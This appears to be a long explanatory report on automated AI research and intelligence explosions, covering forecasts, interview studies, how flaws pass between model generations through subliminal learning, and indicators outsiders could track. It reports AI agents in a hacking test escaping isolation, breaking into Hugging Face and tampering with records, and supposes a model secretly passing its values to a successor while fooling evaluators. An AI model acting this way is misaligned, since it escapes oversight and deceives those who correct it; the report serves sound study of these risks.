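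A company could interrupt this sequence by requiring a person to approve each new model, but competition discourages this. One professor interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) predicts that people will become the bottleneck and that companies will try to remove them "by all means".

In practice, the ability to monitor models might limit the pace more than compute does. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress to depend increasingly on how confident developers are that they can monitor their models. OpenAI's main method is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers, and Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable. If a company refused to train a successor until it could monitor that model properly, its safety research would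 limit how fast it could proceed, however many chips it had.

### Twenty million researchers

Chan and colleagues get their range of 2 million to 200 million automated researchers by dividing the tokens that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the tokens that a model uses for a day's research:

10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The result is 20 million researchers. It falls to 2 million if a day's research takes ten times as many tokens as assumed, and rises to 200 million if it takes a tenth as many.

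The range allows for only a tenfold error, and expert-level AI may need far more compute to run than today's models. If each researcher-day took 100 times as much compute, OpenAI could run 200,000 automated researchers, still far more than the number of human researchers any AI company employs. The calculation also assumes that research gets all the chips OpenAI uses to run its models, leaving none for paying customers.

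Twenty million copies of one model would probably achieve less than 20 million different people of the same ability. Human organisations gain from working in parallel and from combining different specialisms. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether copies of one model can gain from combining specialisms, even if they start with different instructions. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project soon converged on a few approaches, which suggests that lack of variety will be a problem. But copies have an advantage in communication, because an AI chief executive could talk to every worker directly instead of through layers of managers.

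Some of the work can't be split, either. A three-month training run takes three months however many researchers there are, and experiments need chips. Suppose a company replaces 5,000 human researchers with 20 million automated ones, 4,000 times as many, without adding compute for experiments. If labour and compute start out equally important, the gain in total research effort depends on σ, a measure of how easily labour can replace compute. With a σ of 2.58, Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate, research effort grows about 1,300-fold. With a σ of 1 it grows 63-fold, and with 0.5 it doesn't quite double. So even with a correct estimate of the workforce, forecasters could tell little about the speed of research until somebody measured σ.

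The AI workforce would also keep growing. Chan and colleagues calculate that at today's pace of efficiency improvements, it would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. AI prices have fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, partly because hardware has become cheaper. If the workforce grew at the same rate, a hundredfold increase would take between about eight months and two years.

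### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky in 2008, doubts that one AI system or project could pull far ahead of everyone else. He argues that most progress comes from very many small improvements, which many people and firms make and then sell, share or copy. Any single project contributes only a small share of these improvements and depends on others for the rest, so it can't easily outgrow them.

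The history of AI supports the first part of this argument. Genewein and colleagues attribute the improvement in algorithms over the past decade largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the Transformer. The second part has some support too. A researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that such companies know far less about every other field than about AI, so they have strong reasons to trade with the rest of the world instead of automating everything themselves. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast interview with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, makes a similar point. The Industrial Revolution needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower, and very intelligent AI would likewise be only one of many changes behind an economic transformation.

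But Hanson's objection is weaker against millions of automated researchers than against the single self-rewriting program that Yudkowsky pictured. If progress in AI requires many small improvements, those researchers could make them inside one company. They could not so easily gain the knowledge that people get from running hospitals, farms and factories. So Hanson's argument is a stronger reason to doubt that one company could quickly overtake the whole economy than to doubt that AI research could speed up a great deal.

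### What would stay slow

Much of life outside the laboratory would continue at its present pace. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or move up an election date set by the constitution. Clinical trials last as long as patients take to get better or worse. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and suppliers of specialised materials need time to expand.

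Faster research could even make some queues longer. If AI found promising drugs ten times as fast but hospitals tested them at the current rate, most of the new drugs would wait for testing. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that today's institutions have "very, very narrow pipes" for new drug candidates, and asked how to widen them in advance. AI could help, for example by designing trials that yield more information from each patient. Still, Chan and colleagues allow that even AI with generally superhuman abilities might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

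The delays would slow remedies more than harms. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. In computer security, attack and defence are both largely digital, so defenders have a better chance of keeping up. Even there, an organisation may take weeks to approve and install a fix that AI wrote in minutes.

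### Less time to test, legislate and learn

In the worked example with an r of 1.39, AI development reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks. At the faster pace, 11 weeks would bring as much progress as about two years do now. By the end of a similar investigation, the company might no longer be using the models that the investigators had studied.

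Laws would have the same problem, since a legislature can take years to pass one. Lawmakers also often wait until something goes wrong, which works only if they then act before a more serious failure. According to Axios, Anthropic's research institute has proposed a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, which would test how company leaders, boards and governments make decisions under pressure. Such a drill could show who has the authority to stop a training run, but not what a new model would do.

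A recent failure gives some idea of what overseers of a large automated workforce would face. OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation. Chan and colleagues report that the agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board and got on to the internet without permission. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. If research were going ten times faster, a company that paused for two weeks would lose almost five months of progress at today's pace, so it would have a much stronger reason to keep going.

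People might have more time to respond if AI became superhuman in a few fields well before the rest. AI already seems to be more capable in mathematics and hacking than in most other work. Governments could prepare for a general change after seeing a narrower one, though superhuman hacking is itself a serious danger.

### Checks on power

Chan and colleagues argue that companies, states and branches of government can restrain one another only while none can vastly out-think and outperform the others. A fast feedback loop could remove that condition by turning small leads into large ones. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and both begin to improve their AI at ten times today's pace. The rival stays three months behind, but the gap between their systems grows to equal 30 months of progress at today's pace.

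Between states, a modest lead in cyber operations could become decisive. A government that expected its rival to gain such a lead might threaten or attack first, even if the rival had no hostile plans. Within a state, leaders who want to seize or keep power currently need many officials and soldiers to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. The more of their work AI does, the fewer people have to agree. The legislature and the courts would also find it harder to investigate an executive that had much better AI than they did. Pachocki has a similar worry about companies, since a few people with a large computer could carry out projects that used to take thousands of experts.

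Much depends on whether companies release their best research systems or keep them for their own use. Researchers in the interview study often expected companies to keep them. The number is 17 of 25 in the study's abstract, but in its detailed results, only about half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this, while a fifth expected public release and the others gave mixed answers. Those who expected companies to keep their systems mostly mentioned competition and scarce compute. One former researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of compute might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, which would make it wasteful to rent the same chips to customers.

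Companies also have a financial reason to release their systems. A start-up founder in the study argued that AI companies have to raise billions of dollars every year, and that investors want growing revenue. Rivals may also rediscover a company's methods or hire the people who know them. If capable AI spreads quickly enough in these ways, some of the existing checks could survive, but more people would have access to systems that can cause great harm.

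### Benefits and faster safety research

An intelligence explosion could bring the benefits of AI years or decades sooner. Chan and colleagues mention medical cures and, more speculatively, factories that build materials atom by atom. Lower costs could matter as much as new inventions. Genewein and colleagues assume, conservatively, that the compute cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold a year. A task that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A fast self-improvement loop could shorten that wait and let many more people afford research that only a few companies can pay for now.

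Safety research could also speed up, because an automated AI researcher can work on alignment too. OpenAI gives this as one reason for building one. Pachocki says advances in alignment have usually accompanied advances in AI generally. For example, developers could monitor models' written reasoning only after they had built models that reason in writing. He thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's dangerous AI. Anthropic thinks sufficiently aligned models might find solutions that people have missed, or have the sense to stop development if they found none.

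This argument is serious, but it doesn't show that safety would keep up. If capability research and safety research both went ten times faster, safety researchers would get as much done between one model and the next as they do now. But anything that takes calendar time would fall behind, including public debate, new laws and long experience of how a model behaves in ordinary use. Safety research is also harder to score than most capability research, so automation may help it less. Pachocki says no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

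### When could it happen?

*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), published in May, estimates a 30% chance that a leading model will be able to train its successor on its own by the end of 2027, and about a 60% chance by the end of 2028. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, these figures imply a chance of about 43% that it happens during 2028. Clark expects somebody to demonstrate the process with a smaller model within a year or two.

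Clark's main reason is that AI has become good at nearly all the engineering. On CORE-Bench, which asks an AI to rerun the code behind published papers, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. Many of the individual tasks in AI research take a person a few hours, and current models can handle tasks of that length. He also thinks AI could keep improving itself without radical new ideas, though more slowly than with them.

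Clark kept his figure for 2027 down because AI lacked creativity. When mathematicians directed a Gemini model at about 700 open problems left by Paul Erdős, it produced 13 solutions, and they found only one even mildly interesting. That evidence is now out of date. Genewein and colleagues list several much larger results, including a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. These results make 2027 look more plausible than it did in May, though mathematical problems have clear goals. If AI still can't build its successor by the end of 2028, Clark would conclude that the current approach has a fundamental flaw that people will have to fix.

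Clark helps run a company that would profit from this belief, though he calls his view reluctant and bases it mainly on public data. His forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and a company with such a system might still keep people in charge of each step.

OpenAI has also set a date, but for a less demanding goal. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a plan to build a fully automated "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025: *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). The target is now March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions. But OpenAI intends the researcher to work under human supervision, so it would be an advanced form of partial automation. The company says it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely.

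Chan and colleagues extend the trend in METR's time horizon and tentatively expect AI to complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the horizon starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every 129 days, it would reach about seven months of full-time work by June 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach only about five weeks. Even with the longer horizon, half the projects of that length would fail, and someone would have to identify which ones.

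The progress in mathematics has led some people to shorten their forecasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away.

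Erdil is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later that month, he gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. This doesn't directly contradict Clark's 60%, because the two forecasts are about different events. AI could learn to build its successor in 2028 and then improve only slowly, if new ideas became harder to find or experiments needed more chips.

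### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to take part in their study and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, from coding assistants to AI that does research alone, but they disagreed about how difficult it would be. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear route through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. Sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, but only two people clearly dismissed the idea that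 AI could improve itself recursively. Interviewees also disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments, though almost all favoured more transparency.

Both sides have reasons to lean the way they do. Company researchers see results before anyone else, but people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics face the opposite pressure. One doctoral student said raising the subject at a university could make someone look like a crackpot.

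The explanations people gave are more useful than the totals, which are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. The lead author alone identified the themes, and Claude sorted many of the answers into categories.

Some of their answers are also out of date, because they described the AI of the time as able to do one- or two-hour software tasks. The professor who expected companies to remove people from the loop said that an important milestone would be AI writing 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 project in which AI helped translate a program of about 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. The project only partly meets the professor's test, because translating a program is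 easier than writing a new one, as the original shows what the translated version should do.

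## Could a flaw pass from one generation of AI to the next?

A flaw can pass from one AI model to the next, and a harmless one has already done so at OpenAI. Nobody knows whether a serious flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, could survive or grow over many generations. In one experiment, a trait that training did not reward slowly faded over ten generations, but a flaw that earns high scores could spread.

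### How a model could pass on its faults

A model that builds its successor would write much of the training data, the code that scores each attempt and the tests that people use to judge the result. Suppose the model tends to overstate its findings, as today's models often do. Its sample research reports would contain slight exaggerations for the successor to imitate. Its scoring code might give those exaggerations full marks, and its tests might not count them as errors. The successor would then overstate its findings too, perhaps more than the first model did, even though no one intended it.

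A model could also pass on a flaw deliberately. If it had aims that its developers didn't intend, it might try to give its successor the same aims. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors, and Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could corrupt every later one.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question in which a model is designing its successor and must choose between two approaches. It can make the successor genuinely follow the official specification, or it can pass its own values to the successor while making evaluators believe that the successor follows the specification. Choosing the second approach would be a useful warning sign, but a model capable of carrying it out might also hide that preference when tested.

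People catch some faults today because they still read some of the code and data. They will catch fewer as they do less of the work and lose practice at it. Ord adds that bigger jumps between models would take away the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately capable ones. Some agents already act against oversight. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond the limits of a security test and tried to tamper with the records.

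### OpenAI's goblins

In the best-documented case of an inherited fault, several OpenAI models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time, but the habit became much stronger in GPT-5.4.

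OpenAI traced it to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76% of the datasets the company checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. These mentions also became more common without the Nerdy personality, because reinforcement learning doesn't confine a habit to the conditions in which developers reward it.

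Developers then reuse some of a model's answers as training examples, which can strengthen the habit again. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, though it hasn't shown how much of that model's habit came from them.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it also had the habit of mentioning them, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress it in its programming agent. If AI systems built successors much faster, a fault could reach several more models before people found its source. The goblin habit was also unusually easy to detect, since anyone can search for the word. A tendency to overstate results would be harder to detect because there is no keyword to search for.

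### Twenty generations

A simple calculation shows why even a small risk might matter. Call a model sound if it has the aims its developers intended. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a sound model builds a sound successor with probability 0.99, and that an unsound model never does. The probability that the line is still sound after twenty generations is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

A 1% risk in each round becomes an 18% risk over twenty rounds. Clark gives a similar example, in which an alignment technique's accuracy falls from 99.9% to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500.

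The calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every round, that each round's outcome is independent of the others, and that nobody repairs a flawed model. Changing these assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

| Assumption | Probability that the twentieth generation is sound |
|---|---|
| 1% risk in each generation, no repair | 0.82 |
| The same risk, and a 10% chance of repairing a flawed line in each generation | 0.92 |
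| The same risk, and a 50% chance of repair | 0.98 |
| A single 1% risk that decides the outcome for all twenty | 0.99 |
| Risk rises from 1% to 20%, one percentage point per generation | 0.10 |

Repair helps because it keeps a flaw from being passed on forever. If people or other AI systems correct half of all flawed generations, the probability that a given generation is free of flaws stays near 0.98, no matter how many generations there are.

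The odds change if a flaw would have the same cause in every generation. Suppose every generation relies on the same alignment method, which has a 99% chance of working for all of them and a 1% chance of working for none. The line is then more likely to stay sound than in the original calculation, because it faces the risk only once. But if the method fails, every model has the flaw, including those that check the others. The checkers may all miss it, so the chance of repair could be close to zero.

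The last row may be the most worrying, because an alignment method that works on today's models could work less well on more capable ones. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, so the table can't be used to estimate how likely a real line of models is to go wrong, but it suggests that the chance of repair matters about as much as the initial risk.

In experiments, further training has reduced one fault while worsening another. For *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers deliberately gave models various faults. They then had each model label new examples, using methods that favour consistent answers, and trained the model on those labels. Two of the methods reduced a tendency to cheat by exploiting faulty scoring in 80% of runs. But the training reduced flattery in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and usually made it worse. A company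 that tested only for cheating might therefore conclude that the training was making its models safer.

A better approach is to track many signs of change at once. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a "Goal Drift Index", which measures changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern of a system's output as the system improves itself. In tests on three kinds of task, output quality improved while the paper's measures of alignment stayed stable. *SAHOO* leaves open how well the index would work against a system that was trying to evade it, which is the most important case for deliberate corruption.

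### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Filtering worked on goblins because the fault was visible in the training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can also pick up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

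1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves a particular animal, such as owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random-looking numbers.
3. They throw out any answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. They train a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal. It names owls more often than before.

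Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when teacher and student came from the same *base model*, but not when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model from Alibaba. Their explanation is that two copies of a model start with the same internal numbers. The changes to those numbers that give the teacher its preference for owls also slightly alter everything else it produces, including lists of numbers. Training the student to imitate those lists moves its internal numbers in the same direction as the teacher's, so the student develops the preference for owls too.

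A preference for owls is harmless, but researchers have since passed on more worrying traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that always tried to cheat in a chess game it could not win fairly. Students trained only on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French if a question contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5% of such questions and never for questions with a man's name. Faults with a hidden trigger are especially hard to test for, because testers see them only if they think of the right trigger.

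How much this matters for successors depends largely on whether two models must share a base for a trait to pass between them. If they must, developers could avoid the problem by training each major model from scratch, as they usually do anyway. The evidence for this requirement is mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals with Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated model families, and found no transfer in either direction.

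However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between models with different starting numbers, training text, sizes and designs, though it was far weaker than between models of the same origin. When the teacher and student were small Pythia models of the same origin, 97% of the students developed a stronger preference than any comparison student, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting numbers and had seen their training text in a different order, only 19% of students did so, and the typical increase was 0.8 points.

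A shared base mattered much less when the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word, a common way to train one model from another. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, partly because the probabilities can reveal a preference for bears even if no bear appears in the text. When the researchers left animal names out of the calculation, transfer fell sharply, though it didn't always disappear.

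Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary filtered text. An AI building its successor would probably write a lot of such text, so training from scratch seems likely to reduce this kind of inheritance without ruling it out. Companies also make several versions from one base model, and those versions fully meet the condition.

### How robust is the effect?

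Subliminal learning occurs only under some conditions. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small add-on to the student (a common shortcut called LoRA), but not when they adjusted all of the student's parameters. Tang and colleagues did find it with full training, in a small model, so the add-on doesn't seem to be essential. The effect can also depend on whether the test begins with the same standard instruction as the training. One of Nief and colleagues' students mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that instruction and 13% without it, compared with 9% for the original model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found essentially none in the Ministral family of models. Learning why Ministral differs might help researchers protect other models.

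The most relevant experiment for a long line of successors is *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which followed a fondness for owls through ten generations. Most of the steps used only numbers. The trait lasted but weakened instead of compounding, appearing in 56% of test answers at the first generation and 21% at the tenth. The original model never showed it in 300 answers. A measurement of the models' internal activity fell by less than their behaviour did, which suggests that a trait can fade from a model's behaviour faster than it disappears from the model.

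Nothing in those ten generations rewarded the models for liking owls, whereas OpenAI's training did reward mentions of goblins, which became more common. Whether a serious fault persisted would probably depend on whether it helped a model score well. Cheating on tests often helps, so it seems more likely to persist than an arbitrary preference.

Screening the data is only a partial defence. In October 2026, Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Testing the teacher isn't enough either, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to very different degrees. Developers can also examine the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify a trait from how training changed the student's internal numbers, without seeing the data. It also cites earlier work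 which found that the transfer depends on a few places in the data where teachers with different traits would write different things. Leaving those places out of the training mostly prevented the transfer. A method like this could provide the kind of repair that the twenty-generation calculation leaves out, if it works for traits that nobody knows to look for.

### Trusting a smarter successor

Even an AI with good aims would have trouble making sure that a more capable successor shared them. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an idealised version of this problem, in which self-modifying agents act only on what they can prove.

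Suppose an AI runs a power grid and may take an action only after proving that it won't cause a blackout. It wants to hand the job to a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't work out everything the successor will do, because an AI that could do that wouldn't need the successor. It has to argue in general terms:

1. The successor acts only when it has proved that an action is safe.
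2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The difficulty is in step 2. The successor uses the same rules of proof as the first AI, so the first AI would have to prove that its own rules never lead to a false conclusion. Löb's theorem makes this impossible, because a consistent set of rules can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The AI could therefore approve the successor's actions only by proving each one safe in advance, which is the work it was meant to hand over. It could trust a successor with weaker rules of proof, but that successor would in turn need one with even weaker rules.

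Researchers have found partial ways around this obstacle. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists later results showing that idealised agents can keep their goals under certain conditions. Today's models don't act on proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't directly stop them from building successors. Developers rely on tests instead, which have a similar gap. A weaker system can check how a stronger one behaves on problems the weaker one understands, but has to assume that the stronger one will behave equally well on other problems. The survey points out that any earlier guarantees need checking again if an update changes the mechanism that selects later successors.

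### Could AI solve the problem?

One reply to these worries is that a misaligned AI might avoid building a smarter successor because, like people, it couldn't be sure the successor would share its aims. This is probably the weakest reply. It applies only to an AI that cares what happens after its successor takes over, and an AI can tend to exaggerate or cheat without having any such long-term aim. Even an AI with long-term aims might prefer building a risky successor to waiting for people to replace it with a model they chose. If it learned to align successors reliably, it could use the method to preserve the wrong aims.

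A well-aligned model might also refuse to go on, as Anthropic suggests. That would help if the model noticed the danger and its developers listened. But a company under competitive pressure might override the refusal or use a more compliant model. Refusal also gives little protection against flaws that are passed on gradually, because a model with a subtle flaw may see no reason to stop. At best, refusal is an extra safeguard in a line of models that is still mostly sound.

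The most promising reply is that AI could do the alignment research. Pachocki says nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models extend what they learn to new situations, and he thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. If he is right, automated research may be necessary as well as convenient. Claude agents greatly outperformed two human researchers on Anthropic's weak-to-strong problem, which is some evidence that automated research can work.

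But people had chosen that problem and how to score it. Alignment research in general involves many judgments that nobody can score quickly, such as whether a model behaved well because of its aims or because it recognised the test. An AI researcher with a fault could make the same mistake in choosing experiments, interpreting results and writing the report. Thousands of copies with the same fault would not correct one another. Using different models would help, provided developers hadn't trained them on one another's output.

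This reply is therefore strongest while people can still check the work and the models doing it are reasonably trustworthy, and it gets weaker if companies wait until the models are building their successors alone. OpenAI says it can't assume that safety will keep pace with capabilities, and that it does not yet "know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI".

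## How could people outside the companies tell which course AI is taking?

People outside the companies depend mostly on what the companies choose to disclose, because the clearest signs appear inside first. A company can use a new model for its own research before selling access to it, and may never sell access at all. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing.

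Public models give a late and sometimes misleading picture of AI progress. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised one estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. The result surprised METR's team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

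Even when outsiders can see a jump, they may not be able to explain it. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Claude Mythos Preview, considers whether the model improved so much because Anthropic trained it with an unusual amount of compute. The post guesses that training took about 10^27 operations, roughly what the long-term trend would predict, but reports finding no reliable figures for recent models. The cause matters because a jump from extra compute may be temporary, while one from AI speeding up research could lead to more.

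Some information does get out. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), an October article in TIME, describes a report as a rare look at how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers. The AI Security Institute (2026), the British government body that tests advanced AI, also wrote about the subject in a letter to the Prime Minister dated 29 November. According to the German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026), the letter draws on the institute's own tests and on company data, and mentions about 30,000 agents working at once on Anthropic's internal platform.

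The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, discusses what developers could do and what evidence would help governments and the public keep track of the course AI is taking. The institute is concerned that AI could advance faster than people can measure its abilities, assess the risks and test safeguards.

### Fourteen indicators

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen indicators for companies, governments and independent researchers to track. They stress that no single one is reliable and that the indicators are most useful in combination. The paper doesn't sort them by the three courses (levelling off, partial automation and full self-building), but eleven of them could help to tell the courses apart:

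| Indicator | What it could suggest | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | A stall suggests levelling off | Scores also stall when a test becomes too easy |
| Trials of AI alone, people alone and both together | Partial automation if people still improve the result, full self-building if they don't | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | A slower fall suggests levelling off, a faster one suggests a stronger feedback loop | Larger training runs can also make methods look more efficient |
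| Staff reports of productivity | Large gains on only some tasks suggest partial automation | Staff may misjudge the gain, or leave out work they no longer do |
| AI's part in major decisions | Full self-building is closer if people adopt AI's recommendations unchanged | Staff may play down AI's part to protect their reputations |
| Researchers' use of time | More time directing and reviewing AI suggests partial automation | Software can't record thinking away from the screen |
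| Defects in AI's work | Frequent defects suggest that AI still needs people | Checks designed for human errors may miss AI's errors |
| Number of researchers and their performance | A falling number suggests more automation | Funding and the job market also affect hiring |
| Division of compute between activities | More compute for running agents suggests more automation | Busy agents may achieve little |
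| Compute's share of research spending | A rising share suggests more automation | A larger training run also raises it |
| List of what AI may do without approval | Permission to start training runs suggests full self-building | Approval may be a formality |

Compute's share of spending is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on research staff and $6 billion on compute, making compute's share 75%. If it doubles its compute budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 86% even though AI does no more of the research than before. Knowing how the company divides its compute would help, because it would show whether the extra chips were running AI researchers or training the larger model.

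AI's abilities can level off while training keeps getting more efficient, so a graph of efficiency can show steady progress during a plateau. For example, developers might need less and less compute to train a model that scores 50% on a test, while the best score any model can reach stays at 75%.

The number of researchers a company employs could be a misleading sign just before full automation. While AI still needs people to choose directions, each person becomes more valuable, so the company has a reason to hire more. A hiring boom would therefore fit partial automation well, but it wouldn't show that full automation was far away.

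A change in how researchers spend their time can also have two opposite explanations. If they went from spending 40% of their time on review to 10%, AI's work might have become reliable enough to need less checking, or people might have stopped reading it carefully. The company could find out which by checking a random sample of code changes, data analyses and training logs for defects that the original reviewers missed.

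The other three indicators say little about which course AI is on, but a lot about how safe it would be:

- **Planned sabotage.** The company tells an AI to spoil an experiment or hide a flaw in the code, and measures how often its oversight systems catch it. This doesn't show whether an AI would try such things without being told to.
- **Tests for misaligned behaviour.** These look for faults such as deception or cheating for a higher score. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result.
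- **Real incidents.** The company counts attempts by AI to subvert its research and records how serious each one was. If its agents did ten times as much work and the number of incidents doubled, the rate would have fallen by 80%. But a company with poor monitoring would also report few incidents.

Perhaps the best evidence for full self-building would be trials in which people no longer improved AI's work, including its choice of research directions, together with a permission list that let AI start training runs by itself. Both would be needed, because the trials would show only that AI could do the work alone, and the list would show only that the company allowed it to.

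### The companies' own thresholds

The leading companies have published policies that set out which abilities would call for stronger safeguards. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose policies already covered AI that improves AI.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would accept as evidence either an AI agent that is better than human research scientists or a generation of progress that takes a fifth as long as in 2024, sustained for several months. ai-monitor reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first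 model OpenAI has rated High for self-improvement.

A company could meet the speed test for Critical by making progress five times as fast, even if people still chose every research direction. This partial automation could leave overseers with as little time as full automation would.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate thresholds for these two possibilities. One is for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress. The other is for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a similar cost.

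Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has a threshold for speed, which is reached when AI doubles the pace of progress. The company said in August that it had not reached this threshold. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

These policies give outsiders something definite to ask about, but the answers aren't comparable. Companies use different baselines, with one measuring progress against 2024 and another against a longer period. They may also measure different things, such as usefulness to staff or overall speed. A threshold reduces a gradual change to a yes-or-no answer, which hides whether a company is far below the line or just short of it. The company itself usually decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and it would have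 to add safeguards if it had.

### A judgment based on sixteen answers

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 is a good example of how difficult this judgment can be. Its argument about automated research went roughly like this:

1. Anthropic understands AI research better than other fields, so AI's progress there can serve as an early sign of what it could do elsewhere.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 is not close to being able to replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
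3. So it can't fully automate research in AI or in other fields where this could be dangerous.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

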